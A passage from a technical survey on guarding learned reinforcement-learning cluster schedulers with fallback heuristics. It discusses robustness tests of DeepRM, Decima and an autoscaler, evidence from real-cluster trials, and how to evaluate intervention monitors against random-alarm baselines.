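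A fallback that works on one machine can overload the cluster if every machine switches at once. Suppose a service runs on 1,000 servers overclocked to 2.3 GHz and uses 70% of their capacity. A faulty driver update makes the readings invalid everywhere, and each agent follows its safety rule by returning its server to the normal 1.5 GHz. If capacity is proportional to processor speed, it falls by 35%. The same work then needs 107% of the remaining capacity, so queues grow on every server.

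If only 100 servers switch at first, the load rises to about 73%, and engineers have time to find the driver fault. The other 900 keep running without valid readings, which is acceptable when the worst result is wasted power but would be a poor choice if the learned component were overloading machines. The limit on simultaneous switches therefore has to depend on whether a longer period under the faulty policy is worse than a sudden loss of capacity.

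Fallbacks that duplicate work, such as Heimdall's, carry a similar risk. If the drives are 60% busy and the fallback duplicates every request, the load could rise to as much as 120% of capacity. The conformal guard that flagged nearly every storage request would have come close to duplicating them all. An operator can set a limit on duplicates, and the system then sends each request to only one drive once it reaches that limit.

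Guards can also interfere with each other. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another, so that the system alternates between the two. For example, one guard might add replicas when responses are slow, while another removes replicas when memory runs low. Each would pass its own tests, so engineers would have to test them together and decide in advance which one has priority.

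## How good the evidence is that guarded learned schedulers work

An operator has to build a guard, test it and keep its fallback scheduler in working order. That effort pays only if the guarded policy does better than the fallback would do alone. Let $g$ be the policy's gain over the fallback while it works well, $L$ its loss while it is failing, and $b$ the share of time it would spend failing. If the guard catches a share $h$ of the failing time and needlessly takes control for a share $f$ of the rest, the guarded policy's advantage over the fallback is

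$$(1-b)(1-f)\,g - b(1-h)\,L$$

Suppose the policy fails 2% of the time, and jobs take three times as long as under the fallback when it does ($L$ = 200%). Suppose also that the guard catches 90% of failures ($h = 0.9$) and raises false alarms during 10% of normal operation ($f = 0.1$). If the policy normally saves 21% of completion time, it saves about 18% overall with the guard and 17% without it. If it normally saves 3%, it saves about 2% with the guard and does 1% worse than the fallback without it. The guard matters more in the second case, but it can protect a gain of at most 3%, which may not justify running it.

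Both savings are real figures for Decima. Its designers published 21%, and 3% is what other researchers could reproduce from the released code.

### Nine predictions registered in advance

According to the usual explanation, operators avoid reinforcement learning because learned policies cope badly with late data and changing workloads. In June 2026, Khilji and colleagues put this to the test on three widely cited systems: DeepRM, Decima, and an autoscaler that Rossi and colleagues published in 2019. They exposed each one to three disturbances:

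- **Late measurements**, about ten seconds old for DeepRM and the autoscaler. For Decima, they used the longest delay its simulator could represent reliably.
- **Heavier-tailed workloads**, in which a few jobs or requests take far longer than the rest.
- **Corrupted observations**, which are small changes to the policy's input, designed to push it away from its preferred action. The heuristic it competed with still received the true state.

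Before running any of these tests, the researchers recorded nine predictions, one for each combination of system and disturbance. In each case they predicted that the learned scheduler would do worse than the best heuristic included with its code, and they specified the measure, the size of the disturbance and the statistical test. Each test used 30 pairs of runs, with both schedulers given the same workload within a pair.

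The table shows the learned scheduler's advantage. A negative number means the heuristic did better. Slowdown is a job's total time in the system divided by the time it would need on an empty cluster.

| System and measure | No disturbance | Late measurements | Heavier tail | Corrupted observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, average slowdown | 24.5 | 195.7 | 91.8 | 23.6 |
| Autoscaler, cost | −85.8 | 965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
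| Decima, average completion time (simulator units) | 3.0% | 716,396 | 8,044 | 2,001 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that held were both about the autoscaler, which had already performed worse than its heuristic in all 30 undisturbed runs.

The tests asked which scheduler did better under a disturbance, not which one the disturbance hurt more. Corrupted observations cut DeepRM's lead from 24.5 to 23.6, for instance, and this still counts as a failed prediction because DeepRM stayed ahead. (A change that small could be chance.)

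### Why the failed predictions are not proof of robustness

In two of the three tests with late measurements by Khilji and colleagues, the learned scheduler outperformed the heuristic mainly because the heuristic's performance dropped sharply. They do not conclude that learned schedulers are robust.

The researchers compared DeepRM with a packing rule called Tetris. Under delay, the test procedure replaced Tetris's outdated choices with no action in 68.6% of steps. When the researchers instead let Tetris start the first job that fitted, DeepRM's advantage fell by about 63%.

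The autoscaler competed with the bare threshold rule that becomes unstable when data arrive late. The researchers repeated the tests with a controller built to the Kubernetes specification:

| Condition | Autoscaler's advantage over the threshold rule | Over the Kubernetes-like controller |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Late measurements | 965.1 | 23.0 |
| Heavier tail | −106.0 | −52.4 |
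| Corrupted observations | −91.0 | −36.8 |

The learned autoscaler's advantage under delay shrank by a factor of about 42, to 23 units, and the Kubernetes-like controller did better in the other three tests. The advantage under delay also depended on the controller's settings. Across eight configurations it never exceeded 62 units, and the autoscaler did worse than the controller whenever the controller aimed for processor use of 60% or more. An operator with this autoscaler has no reason to build a guard, because the fallback controller alone is better in three conditions and nearly as good in the fourth.

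With no disturbance, the Kubernetes-like controller's cost was 54 units higher than the threshold rule's, presumably because it waits before removing replicas. Under delay, its cost was 942 units lower. A guard switches to the fallback when conditions are bad, so a cautious fallback that does slightly worse in normal service may be a much better choice.

The autoscaler's result also depended on whether it kept learning. The published version, which learns while it runs, beat the threshold rule under delay by 965.1 units, but a frozen copy lost to the rule by 233.7. This matters because an operator might well freeze a policy to make it more predictable.

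Decima differs because its heuristic did not collapse. Khilji and colleagues retrained Decima for the full 10,000 rounds with the released code. The retrained scheduler beat the strongest baseline in the released evaluation, a rule that gives jobs fixed shares of the executors, by 3.0%. The published 21% margin came from a comparison with tuned heuristics on a real Spark cluster, which the released simulator cannot reproduce.

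The researchers then added a scheduler they describe as stronger, which favours the job with the least remaining work. Decima beat it in all four conditions, but by a much larger margin than it beat the fixed-share rule. With corrupted observations, Decima led the added scheduler by about 150,000 units and the fixed-share rule by 2,001. If the runs are comparable, the added scheduler was the weaker of the two, perhaps for the same reason that shortest-job-first did poorly on Spark. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison that matters most for Decima, against a well-tuned fair-sharing rule.

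Decima's result also depended on the size of the delay. When the delay was a quarter of the main setting, the fixed-share rule beat Decima in 24 of the 30 pairs. With the heavier tail, Decima won only 16 of 30, and a few extreme runs produced most of its average lead.

Thirty pairs of runs can show which scheduler is better on average, but they show little about rare failures, which are the main reason to have a guard. Even if none of 30 runs ends in a collapse, the true collapse rate could be as high as 9.5% per run (at 95% confidence). One DeepRM run never finished, in a test outside the planned range with corruption four times as strong as in the main test. The simulators also leave out much of what causes trouble on real clusters, such as programs competing for the same hardware and very short bursts of traffic.

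### What the results mean for monitors of unusual actions

The corrupted observations changed DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8% of states and the autoscaler's action in 20.9% of steps. They also lowered the probability of Decima's target action from 0.341 to 0.279, but none of these changes reversed an overall result.

If a monitor could recognise every decision the corruption changed, and a guard gave those decisions to Tetris, the guard would override about 70% of DeepRM's decisions. This would probably make the cluster slower, because even with the corruption DeepRM's average slowdown was only about 37, against 61 for Tetris. A real monitor would also miss many of the changed decisions, because an action that is wrong for the current state can still be one the policy often takes.

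The reason the changes did so little harm is unknown. One possible explanation was that many waiting jobs are nearly interchangeable, so picking the wrong one hardly matters. Khilji and colleagues tested this by training DeepRM to choose among three jobs instead of ten, but corruption did no more damage than before. Without an explanation, an operator can't assume that changed decisions would be equally harmless on a real cluster.

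The autoscaler poses the opposite problem. It makes roughly 1,500 changes per test window, compared with 56 for the threshold rule. A monitor that learns what is normal from the autoscaler's own record would raise no alarm, because each change is ordinary for that policy. A monitor calibrated on the threshold rule would raise alarms almost constantly. Counting changes over time would reveal the difference between the two policies, but not whether the extra changes do any harm.

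That depends on how much each change counts against a policy. When the researchers raised the weight of changes in the autoscaler's score from 0.01 to 0.30, the threshold rule's lead without disturbances grew about fivefold, to 487 units, although the winner of each test stayed the same. An operator would need a limit like the one in the hundred-rescalings example, and would then have to check how well the policy performs under it.

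### The dispute over why production clusters rarely use reinforcement learning

In *This is why ML-driven cluster scheduling remains widely impractical*, Kuchnik, Park and colleagues (2019) used job records from Google and two research centres to study models that predict how long a job will take, not reinforcement learning. They found three obstacles to ML-driven scheduling.

The records drew too heavily on a few users. On one cluster at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten users submitted 78.9% of the jobs. Removing the 20 most active users made the predictions much worse, which suggests that the models had mostly learned those users' habits.

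Workloads also kept changing. The average prediction error could be more than 40 times larger on one day than on another. At Los Alamos, the predictor needed about a million records, or 850 days of operation, to match the accuracy of one trained on all five years of data.

The third obstacle was that better predictions did not reliably produce better schedules. When Kuchnik and colleagues added random errors to the true job durations in a busy simulated cluster, jobs took longer to complete, but the cluster did almost as much useful work. In a nearly idle cluster, the errors made no difference. At intermediate load, the largest errors happened to give the shortest completion times.

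Larger records have eased the first obstacle, the second remains, and reinforcement learning avoids part of the third because its reward can measure waiting or completion time directly. Other researchers have proposed further explanations. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* describes the difficulty of understanding a neural network as a key hurdle, and presents a method that copies the network's decisions into a readable decision tree. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) reports a significant gap between learned schedulers and practical use, and also trains a simpler model on the learned scheduler's decisions. Safety, the concern raised in *Learning to Score*, may be another reason.

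Khilji and colleagues blame how researchers and journals judge success. A paper showing that a learned scheduler beats a convenient baseline in a simulator is easier to publish than one that tests it against what operators actually run. They add that reinforcement learning has its most credible results in load balancing and simple scaling, where heuristics already work well, so the gain is rarely large enough to justify running a learned component.

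How much a guard helps depends on which of these explanations is right. If learned schedulers are good on average but occasionally dangerous, a guard removes the main obstacle. If the scheduler barely beats the fallback, a guard can't help. A guard also doesn't make a neural network easier to understand, although engineers may be more willing to accept a policy they can't interpret if they can read the rule that overrides it. The evidence does not yet show which explanation is right, and the answer may differ between tasks. The autoscaler seems to gain too little, while Decima's gain over a good heuristic is still uncertain.

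### Recent tests on real machines

*Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (Dongare, Khan and colleagues, 2025) answers some of these objections. Its scheduler, RLTune, handles jobs that train or run neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs). A learned policy ranks the waiting jobs, and a conventional optimisation program decides whether to pack jobs together or spread them out. The policy learned in a simulator from the records of three large GPU clusters. The records from one cluster cover 1.2 million jobs.

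The researchers then ran RLTune on a real cluster of five machines with 13 GPUs and compared it with Slurm, a scheduler that many supercomputers use. On a synthetic sequence of 1,024 jobs, RLTune reduced the time to finish all the jobs by 24.8%, from 14,081 to 10,584 minutes, and the average wait by 30.5%.

RLTune's comparison with Slurm is more relevant than most because operators use Slurm, but the result comes from one small cluster and one sequence of jobs. The paper describes Slurm's priority weights as tuned, yet also states that they were all equal. The test also can't show how much of the gain came from learning, because RLTune changed both the order of jobs and how they share machines. Much of the gain may have come from the optimisation program. In simulation, adding that program and a set of hand-designed inputs improved a version of slowdown by 53% over a policy that had neither.

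RLTune's gains in simulation also depended heavily on the heuristic and the workload. On records from a Microsoft cluster, it cut waiting time by 87.5% compared with first-in-first-out. On Alibaba's records, its completion times were 1.3% longer than those of a heuristic that weighs a job's size, running time and submission time, so there would be no gain for a guard to protect.

Dongare and colleagues point out that quiet batches of jobs can also make a policy look better than it is. They divided the job records into batches of 256 and found that some had almost no waiting while others had hundreds of hours of it. Nearly any order of jobs works in a quiet batch, so a policy can look good without making a decision that mattered. The same is true of a guard tested only on quiet batches.

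Hamzeh's 2026 scheduler, which has three voting components, also ran on a real cluster, with eight machines. Both recent tests were smaller than Decima's in 2019, which used 25 machines, and neither measured what a runtime guard adds. Sinan's guards did run on real machines, but Sinan is a predictor trained by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning.

### A four-way test of a guard

A fair test would run the same workload under four arrangements:

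1. The learned policy alone.
2. The fallback scheduler alone.
3. The policy with its guard.
4. The policy with a guard that intervenes at random, as often as the real one.

Comparing the guarded policy with the learned policy alone shows whether intervening helps, and comparing it with the fallback alone shows whether the learned scheduler is worth keeping. Comparing it with a guard that intervenes at random shows whether the monitor picks the right moments, because any guard will improve results if the fallback is the better scheduler under the test conditions.

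Suppose a service misses its SLO in 10% of minutes under the learned policy and 2% under the fallback. With a guard that gives the fallback control half the time, the service misses its SLO in 5% of minutes. If each minute's outcome depended only on which scheduler was in charge, switching to the fallback at random for half the time would give 6%. Of the five-point improvement over the policy alone, four points would then come from running the fallback half the time and one from the monitor's choice of when to run it.

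On a real cluster, the result for a guard that intervenes at random has to be measured in an experiment, because the fallback starts with the queues the policy left. The random guard's interventions should also last as long as the real guard's, since 60 separate minutes under the fallback are not equivalent to one continuous hour. If the test covers calm and overloaded periods, it is useful to match the guards' intervention rates either over the whole test, which credits the monitor for recognising an overload, or within each period, which credits it only for choosing when to intervene during the overload.

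Evaluations should report harm, performance and intervention rate separately, because a single score can hide a serious problem, as the autoscaler's score hid its 1,500 changes. Averages can also hide problems. In *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, two conventional schedulers met about 51% of soft deadlines under heavy load, yet at least one client had none of its deadlines met. The learned scheduler met 62% of deadlines for its worst-served client. Measures of harm should therefore cover the worst-served user and the longest breach as well as the average.

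Estimating how often rare failures happen takes many more runs than estimating average performance. To show with 95% confidence that a guarded scheduler fails in fewer than 1% of runs, an operator needs 299 runs without a failure. Causing failures deliberately takes less time, but the result then covers only the kinds of failure the testers thought to cause.

### Studies that include a random guard

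Published tests of cluster schedulers don't seem to include a random guard. The accelerator study comes closest to meeting the other requirements. It reports hard deadlines, soft deadlines and the fallback rate separately, and repeats the test with the guard off. The fallback alone would meet every hard deadline and serve no soft requests, because the reference schedule contains only the hard jobs. A random guard would be less informative in this study because the guarantee on hard deadlines comes from a proof.

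Two studies from outside scheduling included random interventions. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) used 19 games and simulated robot tasks. A policy trained on one set of tasks was tested on unfamiliar ones and could hand control to an expert program, with a penalty for doing so. Some methods handed over control when the policy seemed uncertain or its input looked unfamiliar, and one did so at random with a fixed probability.

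Asking an expert for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several of the 19 environments, and no method was best in more than three. But Danesh and colleagues tuned the random method's probability for good results instead of matching it to the rate at which a detector asked for help, so its success may show the value of asking the right number of times. The expert had also trained on the unfamiliar tasks, whereas a cluster's fallback scheduler is usually worse than the learned policy in normal conditions.

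Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, did match the rate. They tested monitors on two robot policies in simulation, where an alarm stopped the robot and restarted the task. They measured the expected cost of completing a task, counting one restart as 1 and a typical successful attempt as 0.1. There were 15 combinations of monitor and test set:

| Comparison | Combinations in which the monitor was clearly better |
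|---|---|
| Never intervening | 0 of 15 |
| Random alarms at the same rate | 5 of 15 |

By conventional measures of detection and timing, the same monitors had passed 61 of 75 checks. The problem was the harm done by false alarms. One monitor counted the steps since the robot had last made progress. To be worth using on one of the main test sets, it could raise false alarms in no more than about 1% of successful attempts, but it raised them in 7.25%. Even for a monitor that caught every failure, the limit would have been only 2% to 3.3% on the two main test sets.

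Beating random alarms was also too easy a test. The researchers reversed the progress monitor's score, so that it raised alarms when the robot was doing well, and it still beat random alarms on all four of its test sets. This may be because the timing of an alarm affects its cost even when the alarm is wrong. A fair test therefore also needs a comparison with no guard, and perhaps one with a very simple rule. Stopping every attempt at step 168, for example, had almost the same cost as never intervening, and a much lower cost than using the progress monitor.

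The table shows which comparisons the closest studies made:

| Study | Policy alone | Fallback alone | Guarded policy | Random guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator scheduler | Yes | Known from its design | Yes | No |
| Guards for Sinan | Yes | In a chart only | Yes | No |
| Guards for video streaming | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Danesh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a tuned rate |
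| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, at the same rate |

(The video-streaming study had a random baseline too, but it chose the picture quality at random, not the moments to intervene.)

In the robot experiments, one monitor did reduce the cost on a weakened policy that failed in 34% of attempts, so guards can help. Replacing the restart with a short recovery movement cut the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but this was not enough to show a benefit on the two main test sets. When thresholds were chosen to minimise cost, five of eight set-ups never raised an alarm in the final test. For a scheduler that seldom fails and has a high-cost fallback, the best threshold may likewise be one that almost never triggers.

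Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured the effect of each intervention by saving the simulator's state during a run and replaying it with and without the intervention, more than 128,000 times in all. An operator can't rewind a live cluster, but could do the same in a scheduling simulator by saving the queues and placements at each alarm, then continuing once under the policy and once under the fallback. The results would depend on how accurately the simulator models overload.
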